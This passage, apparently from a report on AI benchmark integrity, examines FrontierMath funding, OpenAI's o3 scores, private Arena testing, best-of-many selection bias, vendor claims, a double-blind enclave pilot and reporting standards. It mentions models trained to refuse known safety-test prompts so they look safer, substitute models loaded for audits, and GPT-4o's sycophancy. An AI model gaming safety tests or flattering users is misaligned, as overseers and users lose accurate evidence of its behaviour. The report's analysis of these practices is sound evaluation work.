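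The fuller statement also weakened one of Besiroglu's reassurances. He had said that Epoch could check OpenAI's scores independently with a held-out set the company had not seen. But Epoch was still finishing that set, and OpenAI would be able to read its questions. So when OpenAI announced its 25.2 percent score, nobody outside the company had a finished held-out set to check it with.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to use the problems for training. A verbal promise is hard to enforce, and this one covered only training. A developer could honor it and still test every experimental version of a model on the problems, keeping whichever changes raised the score. The finished model would then be partly fitted to the test. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, also denied that the company had done this, writing that it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development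 of o3 at all. The AI critic Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and asked the company to explain exactly how it had used its access.

The o3 score is some evidence that OpenAI didn't train on the solutions, because a model trained on more than 200 worked solutions would probably have scored well above 25 percent on the same problems. The score doesn't rule out subtler uses, and readers in December 2024 couldn't have considered the question because they didn't know that OpenAI had the solutions.

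Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish the same information without being asked. The pages that now show FrontierMath scores state that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

### Two scores for o3

After OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch ran its own test, and the model scored about 10 percent. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, dated the result to 18 April and noted that it was lower than the score OpenAI had originally stated.

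The gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores has several innocent explanations. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's figure of over 25 percent came from a setting that gave the model a lot of computing power, and the results OpenAI published in December also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. Epoch's results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, adds that OpenAI may have used better scaffolding and that the two tests used different sets of problems, 180 for OpenAI and 290 for Epoch.

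The change of problems can't explain most of the gap. The released model solved 10 percent of the 290 problems, or 29. Even if all 29 were among the 180 that OpenAI had used, the model would have scored only about 16 percent on OpenAI's set.

The model OpenAI released also differed from the one tested earlier. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, had tested o3 before its release. It found that every version on sale was smaller than the one it had tested, and that OpenAI had tuned the public model for chat and product use. An OpenAI employee likewise said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* concluded that readers should treat results from unpublished models with caution.

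OpenAI may have measured its December score honestly, but the model it tested was not for sale and cost more to run than all but a few customers would pay. Most people who saw the headline score presumably thought it described the coming product. Keeping the questions secret would not have prevented that misunderstanding.

### What the held-out problems can show

The held-out problems are the most direct check on whether OpenAI's access has raised its scores. FrontierMath has four tiers of difficulty, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports what OpenAI could see when Epoch tested GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model. In Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI had access to all 290 private questions and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, which contains the research-level problems, it had access to 28 questions and their solutions, but not to the other 20.

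| Problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

In the easier tiers, the model did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI held, as one would expect if access helped, but in Tier 4 it did much worse on them. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the results give no good evidence of an unfair advantage.

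With only 53 withheld solutions, the gap in Tiers 1 to 3 would have to reach about 15 percentage points to be statistically significant, so a real advantage of ten points could easily go undetected. Withholding only the solutions is also weak protection, because a company that has the questions can pay a mathematician to solve them. The Tier 4 arrangement is better because Epoch also withholds the questions.

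By late 2026, OpenAI's models scored too high for early access to explain the results. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98 percent on Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems the tier then had. Later that month, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch had removed seven problems from the tier in June. Even if all seven had been among the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see, 13 hidden problems would have remained, and Astra solved at least 12 of them.

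Epoch made those removals as part of a larger correction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch found errors in 42 percent of all the problems, corrected 135 and dropped 12. Few outside mathematicians could have spotted the mistakes, because only 12 problems were public and Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to share the ones OpenAI had commissioned. Companies had been publishing scores on the flawed set since 2024.

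Errors in the old answer key might help show whether a model has seen it. A model that gives one of the key's wrong answers could have made the same mistake as the problem's author, but many such matches would be hard to explain by chance.

### Why developers pay for benchmarks

Epoch approached several potential funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. FrontierMath's problems take professional mathematicians a long time to write and check, and they soon stop being a useful test. Scores on the benchmark went from 2 percent to near-perfect on its hardest tier in less than two years. If Epoch had refused developers' money, it might have produced a much smaller benchmark or none, and the public would know less about what AI models can do.

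Developers also need tests that their models have not seen. A company that trains on its test questions loses its measure of progress and might then spend large sums on a method that doesn't work. OpenAI distrusted Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench for this reason and built a harder replacement. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), by three Google researchers, compares a contaminated model to a student who has accidentally seen the exam questions, making a perfect score meaningless.

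This is a good reason to believe that developers want some clean tests, but a weaker reason to trust a particular published score. A company's researchers want an accurate number, while its marketing staff want a high one. The company needs only one uncontaminated benchmark to guide its research, and it can keep that one private while it advertises a flattering result on another.

Developers can pay for a test without getting special access to it. Epoch charged xAI for evaluating its Grok 4 model on FrontierMath, and xAI also provided computing credits. But Epoch signed no nondisclosure agreement and published the result, in which Grok 4 solved one of the 48 Tier 4 problems (2 percent). Connection errors affected eight of the 48 attempts, and Epoch generally marked those attempts as wrong, so the score partly reflects technical problems. Because the published score was unfavorable to xAI,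 the case is fairly good evidence that Epoch kept its promise of editorial independence.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes a newer benchmark, for which Epoch took a grant from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. The benchmark consists of research problems that no mathematician has solved, each with a computer program that can check a proposed solution. Epoch sells access to these programs to help pay for more problems, and promises to offer it to all buyers on the same terms and never exclusively. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) applies the same idea to 68 open problems, for which a model must produce a proof that a computer can verify. Astra solved two of them (3 percent) with a budget of $300 per problem.

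A company that funds a benchmark of unsolved problems gets no answer key, because none exists. But such benchmarks only work when a computer can recognise a correct answer. No program can reliably tell, for example, whether a chatbot responded well to someone describing suicidal thoughts. Most safety benchmarks will therefore still need hidden questions and human graders.

### Other money between developers and testers

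When a developer writes its own benchmark, it has all four powers. OpenAI had all four over the decoy tests that GPT-5.6 Sol often failed and Astra passed. It had good reason to write such tests after the Hugging Face incident, and probably understood that failure better than anyone. But other testers can't confirm the improvement unless OpenAI gives them the tasks, and it would probably have been less eager to advertise a test on which Astra had done worse.

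Developers also run outside benchmarks on their own models. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) states that Google computed its models' scores itself on two coding benchmarks. For one, it averaged five runs using an internal version of its own coding software. For the other, it took rival models' results from a public leaderboard. Google discloses all this, so a careful reader can allow for it, but a company will naturally work harder to get the best out of its own model than out of a competitor's.

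For a third benchmark, Google used a leaderboard run by Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Meta, a competitor of Google, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. Google's willingness to cite the leaderboard is mildly reassuring, because a rival has reason to complain about a ranking that favours Meta. Smaller developers have less influence, and a leaderboard can favour large developers without any payment, for instance by letting them test many private versions of a model.

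AI developers also pay the companies that supply human judges. Microsoft hired Surge AI, which provides expert raters, to compare its model MAI-Thinking-1 with others on 1,276 tasks. The raters, who did not know which model had written which answer, preferred Microsoft's model to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Microsoft reported this in its launch announcement. Blind rating stops the judges from favouring the client, but the client can still choose which models to compare with its own and leave an unfavourable result out of the announcement. Surge uses the comparison to advertise to other developers, so it has an interest in satisfying clients as well as in producing accurate ratings.

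VentureBeat's *Gemini 3 Pro scores 69% trust in blinded testing* describes a ranking by Prolific as "vendor-neutral". Prolific sells human data for AI development, so offending any AI vendor could lose it business. That risk may well keep it neutral between vendors, but it also gives Prolific less reason to publish results that would embarrass them all.

Industry consortia share the cost of benchmarks among many companies. MLCommons, whose members include AI developers and chip makers, produces AILuminate, a benchmark that checks how models respond to hazardous requests. Its working groups define the hazards and the rules for what counts as a bad answer. Outside suppliers write the prompts under strict nondisclosure terms, and MLCommons does not share them widely, even within the working groups. This sensibly lets member companies influence the design without getting the questions, although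 an industry group could still define harm in a way that lets all its members' models pass.

Some evaluators refuse AI companies' money but accept free use of their models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, takes no money from frontier AI companies or their executives. It does accept credits for using models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Credits are a milder conflict of interest than fees because they can't pay salaries. Six companies donate them, so AVERI could also lose one donor without closing. But large tests of these models are expensive, and a company that withdrew its credits would make its own model harder for AVERI to test.

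### The double-blind pilot

Early access to the questions is especially harmful in a safety benchmark, because a developer that knows which dangerous requests are on the test can train its model to refuse those requests, making the model look safer than it is. A developer can also include test questions in its training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research as strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models.

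Testing a commercial model usually reveals the questions to its developer. The evaluator sends them to the developer's servers, where they are readable, and has to trust the developer's promise not to keep them. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Trask and colleagues know of no case where an outside evaluator got a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

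In August 2026 AVERI, Google, MLCommons and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, published a way around this problem. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, inside a secure enclave, a computer that encrypts its working memory with keys its owner can't read. Each processor contains a secret that it uses to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. An outsider can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates to confirm which software will handle the data.

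The procedure works like this:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares its questions and any code of its own. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had ever processed. They dealt with subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.
2. One side starts the enclave, which gives it the power to switch the machine off but no other privilege. The pilot ran on Google's own cloud service.
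3. Each side asks for the signed fingerprint and compares it with the software that it expects.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, the two sides can exchange dummy versions of the model and the questions to work with.
5. Each side uploads its encrypted material and its code. It can black out trade secrets in the code, but the hidden parts may use only approved basic operations, none of which can send data out of the machine.
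6. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
7. The enclave puts the questions to the model and releases the result to whichever side they agreed on. In the pilot only AVERI could decrypt the prompts and the model's answers. AVERI's staff graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test in the same way, with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the British institute, used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset. According to Trask and colleagues, the encryption adds less than 5 percent to the computing required, and most of the effort goes into legal agreements and code review.

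The setup is designed so that Google never sees the questions and AVERI never sees the weights. The pilot fell short of this design. Google's engineers could not run Gemini with open-source components alone, so part of the code remained proprietary. AVERI went ahead knowing that it could neither inspect that code nor confine it to the approved operations.

Another weakness was that Google was both the cloud company and the developer being tested. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude, which is a reasonable assumption when the cloud company has no interest in the data. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running, and outsiders could not rebuild the operating system from its source code to confirm that it matched. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and plan to work on them.

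Sabotaging its own security product would have hurt Google more than a better result on a small model from July 2025 would have helped it, so the pilot's result was probably sound. Google would be much more tempted to cheat on a test that decided whether it could release a new flagship model. Running the enclave on another company's cloud would reduce the problem, but Google would then have to trust a competitor's machines with its most valuable weights. Flagship models also need many linked processors, and the pilot used one.

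The enclave does not affect who controls disclosure. The participants published their method without a score, so the public learned that such a test is possible but not how Gemini performed. AVERI took no payment for the work, but only the company it assessed received its findings, which makes the assessment no more useful than an internal test to anyone deciding whether to trust the model.

The account of the pilot also comes largely from interested parties. Half of the 30 people who signed the technical report work at Google, and its lead author, Andrew Trask, is affiliated with both Google and OpenMined. Google, Microsoft and Meta were among the early funders of the software, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The weaknesses listed in the report are easier to believe because admitting them went against these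 parties' interests.

Hiding the questions does not solve the o3 problem either. AVERI could not examine the weights, and a developer could load a slower or more cautious version of a model than the one it sells. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose using similar hardware to let customers verify that the model they are talking to passed the audit. They have built a prototype. A developer would have to run its commercial service on such hardware too, and repeat the audit whenever it changed the model.

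## Which test results companies run and publish

A company can publish only accurate test scores and still give a false impression, because it usually runs more tests than it reports. It chooses which model version, settings, benchmarks and competitors to include. OpenAI's first o3 score, for example, came from a version of the model that it never sold. Developers commonly test many versions and report only the best, and the effect of this selection can be calculated.

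### The best of many tries

If a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model once each, the scores will scatter around the same true value, because each includes some random error from the particular questions or judges used. The highest score is the one with the largest random error in its favor.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a single score has a 97.72 percent chance of landing less than two standard deviations above its true value. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.9772 to the power of 27, or about 54 percent, so there is a 46 percent chance that at least one version scores at least two standard deviations above its true value.

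The average error in the best of N scores, in standard deviations, is the integral of x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) over all x. Φ(x) is the chance that one error falls below x, and φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x.

| Versions tested | Average error in the best score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

A developer gets much of the benefit from the first few tries, so even a strict limit on the number of versions would leave some bias.

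The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. If 27 versions of a model each refuse 90 percent of harmful requests, and the developer tests each with its own 200 requests, the scores will have a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. The best score will be about 94 percent on average. That score suggests 40 percent fewer failures, but the version that earned it is no safer than the others. The developer can easily correct for this by testing the chosen version again on fresh requests and publishing that score, since the luck won't carry over.

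Taking the best result is reasonable when the developer wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all, as in OpenAI's simulated network attacks, where one success in 16 attempts was enough. In such tests, choosing the best result makes the model look more dangerous.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. A model with a 20-point lead over another should win about 53 percent of their contests, and one with a 100-point lead about 64 percent.

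In April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had openly labelled the ranked version "experimental", but many people assumed that it was the public one. Users soon noticed that the public release lacked the ranked version's expressive, emoji-filled answers. LMArena's operators published more than 2,000 of the contests between models and said that Meta seemed to have optimised the model for human approval.

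*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) then showed how much private testing had preceded the release. The researchers combined records of 2 million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 random contests from early 2025, along with the anonymous models' answers about who they were. They traced 27 private versions to Meta, or 43 including the site's separate leaderboard for images, and 10 to Google. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of versions they withdrew.

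Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard, so they could test the effect directly. They submitted two identical copies of one model under different names, without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95 percent margin of error of about 21 points either way, so the standard deviation was about 11. With that much error, the highest score among 27 equally good versions would on average be about 21 points too high.

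Meta's actual gain is unknown, because Singh and her colleagues couldn't see the private scores. Its 27 versions presumably differed, and choosing among different versions also selects for whatever voters happen to like. When Cohere submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers' simulation of a best-of-many strategy is less useful than this test. Its result depends on how much they assumed the versions would vary, and they give inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

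Arena replied that the simulation had nothing to do with its real scores and that the gain was only about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. That figure is plausible, since a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of roughly 6 points and the best of 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard deviations too high, which gives about 14 points. Arena also pointed out, correctly, that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. But a developer that publishes only its highest score is exploiting that noise.

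Arena's broader defence was that private testing helps developers find their best model, and that any large gain must come from real improvement. But the improvement may be confined to what Arena's voters reward. The Cohere team trained three copies of a model on different shares of Arena data. On 500 Arena prompts, the copy with the largest share, 70 percent, beat a Llama model 49.9 percent of the time, compared with 23.5 percent for the copy with none. On a general knowledge benchmark, the 70 percent copy scored slightly lower than the copy with none, at 65.9 percent against 66.5 percent. Arena fairly objected that an AI judge had decided the contests, so the result doesn't measure a gain on the live leaderboard. It still suggests that a developer can make a model much better at Arena's questions without making it better at much else.

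Access to those questions was unequal. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7 percent. On some days, a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34 percent of contests, but no model from the startup Reka appeared in more than 3.3 percent. The researchers also counted 205 models that the site had quietly stopped showing, though it listed only 47 as retired. Arena answered that it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that any developer could submit private versions under a policy it had published in March 2024. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

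Arena has since changed some of its rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, treats a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. A developer that wants a ranking shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena now publishes a list of retired models. These rules deal well with the Llama 4 problem. The new votes also dilute a lucky score, but if the old votes still count, an equal number of new ones removes only half of the gain from luck.

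Singh and her colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, for example to three. Arena adopted neither change, though these two would have done the most to reduce selective reporting. Developers may still test as many versions as the site's capacity allows, and Arena still shares private results only with the developer.

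### Topics that companies leave out

Developers compete to appear on leaderboards but publish little or nothing about many of the harms their models might cause. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of which were entirely third-party. They looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They scored a topic 0 if the report didn't mention it, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret.

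Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The gap comes partly from the method. A developer's report scores 0 on every topic it leaves out, whereas an academic paper enters the sample only because it studies one of the topics, and its omissions don't lower the third-party average. The comparison is therefore better evidence that developers omit topics than that outsiders do better work. Reuel and her colleagues also scored only how fully a source described its tests, not how good the tests were.

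Developers covered sensitive content more consistently than any other topic. One interviewee said that companies worry about reputational harm and already list toxic output as a corporate risk. Only 8 percent of developers' reports mentioned the conditions of data workers, and outsiders rarely covered them either. Among well-known companies, Google averaged 1.30 across the seven topics, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74, Anthropic 0.51 and the French developer Mistral 0.32.

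Reporting on environmental costs has clearly declined, from an average score of 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. The companies evidently knew how to report these costs, so the decline looks like a choice. One person from a commercial developer told Reuel and colleagues that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoided it so as not to look bad. The researchers also describe a decline in reporting on bias, but this is less certain because the average for the last quarter they studied was the highest since early 2023.

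The researchers interviewed only ten people, so their comments illustrate motives without showing how common they are. An employee of a commercial developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". If so, a missing result often means that nobody ran the test, and the company has no finding to hide or disclose.

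Outsiders with access to a model can fill some of these gaps, for example by testing it for bias, but they cannot find out how much energy its training used or what its data workers earned. The study did not cover dangerous abilities such as help with weapons, where outsiders depend even more on developers. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a company-by-company comparison by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, lists detailed biological tests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 but no evaluations of chemical risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the public knows particularly little about models that companies use only internally.

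### Vendors' claims and outside tests

Outsiders can check whether a company's published figures were representative by repeating its measurements. A well-known early case is Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which supplies medical record software to many American hospitals, reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

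In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis tool on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the tool raised an alarm in 18 percent of stays but missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis. About one alarm in eight was correct.

Epic objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals do before they switch on the alerts. Adjusting the alert threshold can trade missed cases for false alarms, but it can't change the AUC, which covers every threshold. Retraining the tool on a hospital's own patients could change the AUC, and Epic recommended this when it overhauled the product in 2022. So Epic's original figures may have been accurate for the hospitals where it measured them, but other hospitals had little reason to expect the same performance.

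Companies selling AI research tools to lawyers made bolder claims. These tools search a database of legal documents and give the results to a language model to keep it from inventing cases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said the technique reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested the products with more than 200 legal questions. The researchers registered the questions in advance so that they couldn't drop any after seeing the answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or falsely said that a source supported it.

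By that definition, the tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. LexisNexis's product answered 65 percent of the questions accurately. Westlaw's answered 42 percent accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two tools. The third, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent of the questions. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, so the technique probably reduced hallucinations.

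Both vendors disputed the results. LexisNexis replied that it had promised real, linked citations, not perfect answers. Its wording allows that reading, because an answer can link to a real case and still misstate what the court decided. But few lawyers would expect invented law from a product advertised as "hallucination-free".

Thomson Reuters complained that the first version of the study had tested Ask Practical Law AI, which it didn't sell for general case research. The Stanford researchers said the company had refused them access to its Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated more than Ask Practical Law AI.

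The company also said its own tests showed about 90 percent accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask. Magesh and his colleagues had chosen their questions partly to expose weaknesses, so their 42 percent figure probably understates how well the tool did in everyday use. The 90 percent figure could be right, but customers had no published test to check it against. Customers needed results on a sample of real questions chosen by someone other than the vendor, which neither side supplied.

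More recent comparisons also show that accurate figures can give a misleading impression. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's own set it was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on one science benchmark, confirming that figure.

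The difference came from the tests. DeepSeek V4 roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on public mathematics and science benchmarks, scoring 96 percent to Opus's 94 on one and 90 to 91 on another. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and Opus 60. DeepSeek couldn't have reported a PortBench score, so its choice of benchmarks doesn't prove that it was hiding a weakness. CAISI works for a government that wants to show that American AI is ahead. But it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which prevents the kind of selection it found in DeepSeek's report.

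Two months later, Z.ai, another Chinese developer, placed its GLM-5.2 between two of Anthropic's newer models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agreed that it was probably the best coding model with downloadable weights. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8, and it also scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without Z.ai's custom prompt. Such prompts are legitimate, but a customer who doesn't use one won't get the advertised performance.

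Z.ai published no results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, its resistance to attackers who try to hijack it, or its safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop working attacks in ten test tasks, and that it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. But CAISI also found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. Since that result would have helped sell the model, Z.ai may have published no safety results because it hadn't run the tests.

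### What a full report would contain

Readers can detect some of these problems if a company explains how it ran each test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organisations. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

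1. Threat relevance: what danger the test concerns, what score would rule it in or out, and an example question with an answer.
2. Construction and grading: how many questions there are, who or what grades them, and how far the graders agree.
3. Elicitation: exactly which model version the company tested, which safeguards were switched on, and how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability.
4. Performance: average or best scores, the number of runs, the margin of error, and results under other conditions.
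5. Baseline: how human experts did on the same questions, or a reason for leaving them out.
6. Interpretation: what the company concluded, what result would have changed its mind, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements among them.

Some of these details could help an attacker. The standard lets the company omit those details if an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, has seen them and says so in the report.

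An accurate test result can mislead when it comes from an easier version of a test. OpenAI's 2025 report on o3 used a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer, and o3 tied with its predecessor o1 at 59 percent. SecureBio, which built the test, recommends a harder version that requires the model to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, according to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The easier format hid an increase in a dangerous ability. OpenAI's choice was not necessarily deliberate, since SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report.

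Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with those of human experts. The comparison showed only that the new model was somewhat better. Reed and his colleagues added expert scores from other published work and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test, so the comparison isn't exact, but it would still have alarmed readers far more than the original chart.

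Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, those for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they assessed, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the result that would have changed the company's conclusion. OpenAI's best-described test fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19.

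The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the scores measure how far ordinary practice fell short of the standard rather than broken promises. All three assessors had helped write STREAM and so had some interest in finding it useful, but they sent the companies their judgments and considered the objections. STREAM does not assess the quality of the tests, so a bad test could score well if it was thoroughly described.

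Reed and his colleagues thought that reports were becoming more detailed, and some documents from 2026 support this. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for these outside tests, the kind of information covered by the third group of criteria. In May 2026, OpenAI published safety scores for GPT-5.5 Instant that were worse than its predecessor's in several categories. Its score on requests for gore fell from 0.867 to 0.703, and OpenAI marked this and one other fall as statistically significant.

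OpenAI also printed the scores of four successive models in that report, so readers could see that performance on hateful content had fallen from 0.923 to 0.827. A comparison with only the previous model would not have shown the whole decline. By August, OpenAI was comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with one earlier model, and it warned that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable because its tests and graders change. The warning is honest and useful, but it means that only OpenAI can follow its safety record over time, by running old models on the new tests.

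STREAM has a larger gap, because it applies only to the tests that a company chooses to report. A developer could describe ten benchmarks perfectly, leave out an eleventh, and still satisfy every criterion. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting tests of all kinds, comes closer to addressing this gap. It would have companies state whether they ran the test on earlier versions without reporting the results, whether the reported version differs from the released one, and any legal or strategic reasons for keeping results private.

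A company that wants to conceal a result can leave those questions blank or answer them falsely. The proposal mentions one safeguard, a cryptographic commitment. Before testing, the developer would publish a hash of its plan, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. When the developer later published the plan, readers could recompute the code to confirm that the plan was unchanged, then check whether any planned test was missing from the results. The developer could still run tests that it had left out of the plan, but it could no longer quietly drop a planned test because the result was bad.

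## Policy documents, attestations and certificates as evidence of behaviour

AI companies also offer proof of safety that contains no test results, such as published policies, signed statements and certificates from outside firms. These documents are good evidence of what a company has promised and some evidence of how it organises its work. They are evidence of how its models behave only if someone has tested the conduct they describe.

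### From a written rule to a model's conduct

Suppose a company has a rule that its coding assistant must ask before it deletes a customer's files. A customer who wants to rely on the rule needs five things to be true:

1. The rule exists. The company has written it down and adopted it.
2. The rule is well designed. If it covers deleting files but not overwriting them, the assistant can obey it and still destroy the customer's work.
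3. The company applied the rule over a period, for example by checking every new version for unrequested deletions before release.
4. The assistant asked first when testers gave it chances to delete files.
5. The assistant asks first in use, with real customers and in situations the testers never thought of.

Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* separates process evidence, which concerns the procedures a developer follows, from behavioural evidence, which comes from observing the model. Most of the documents that companies publish or show to customers are process evidence.

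| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | The rule exists, and readers can judge its design | Whether staff follow it |
| Signed company attestation | A named person or company has accepted responsibility for a claim | Whether the claim is true |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A system for managing AI exists and meets a standard, with some evidence that staff use it | How safe any model is |
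| SOC 2 Type I report | Controls were well designed on one date | Whether they worked afterwards |
| SOC 2 Type II report | Controls were well designed and worked over some months | Whether the model behaves well |
| Behavioural testing | The model behaved as described in the tests | Situations the tests left out |
| Monitoring and incident records | How the model behaved in use | Failures that nobody noticed |

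A signed attestation can concern any of the five. "We have a policy on deleting files" is easy to check but of little value. "Our assistant never deletes files without asking" would be very valuable if true, but the signature adds only the signer's exposure to consequences if the claim is false.

Even good tests don't settle how a model behaves in use. A model that makes no mistakes in 3,000 tests could still fail as often as once in 1,000 requests, because the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests. At a million requests a day, that would be 1,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and often they don't. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o in a way that made it more sycophantic, meaning quicker to flatter users and agree with them. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out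 that OpenAI's written rules for its models already prohibited this.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

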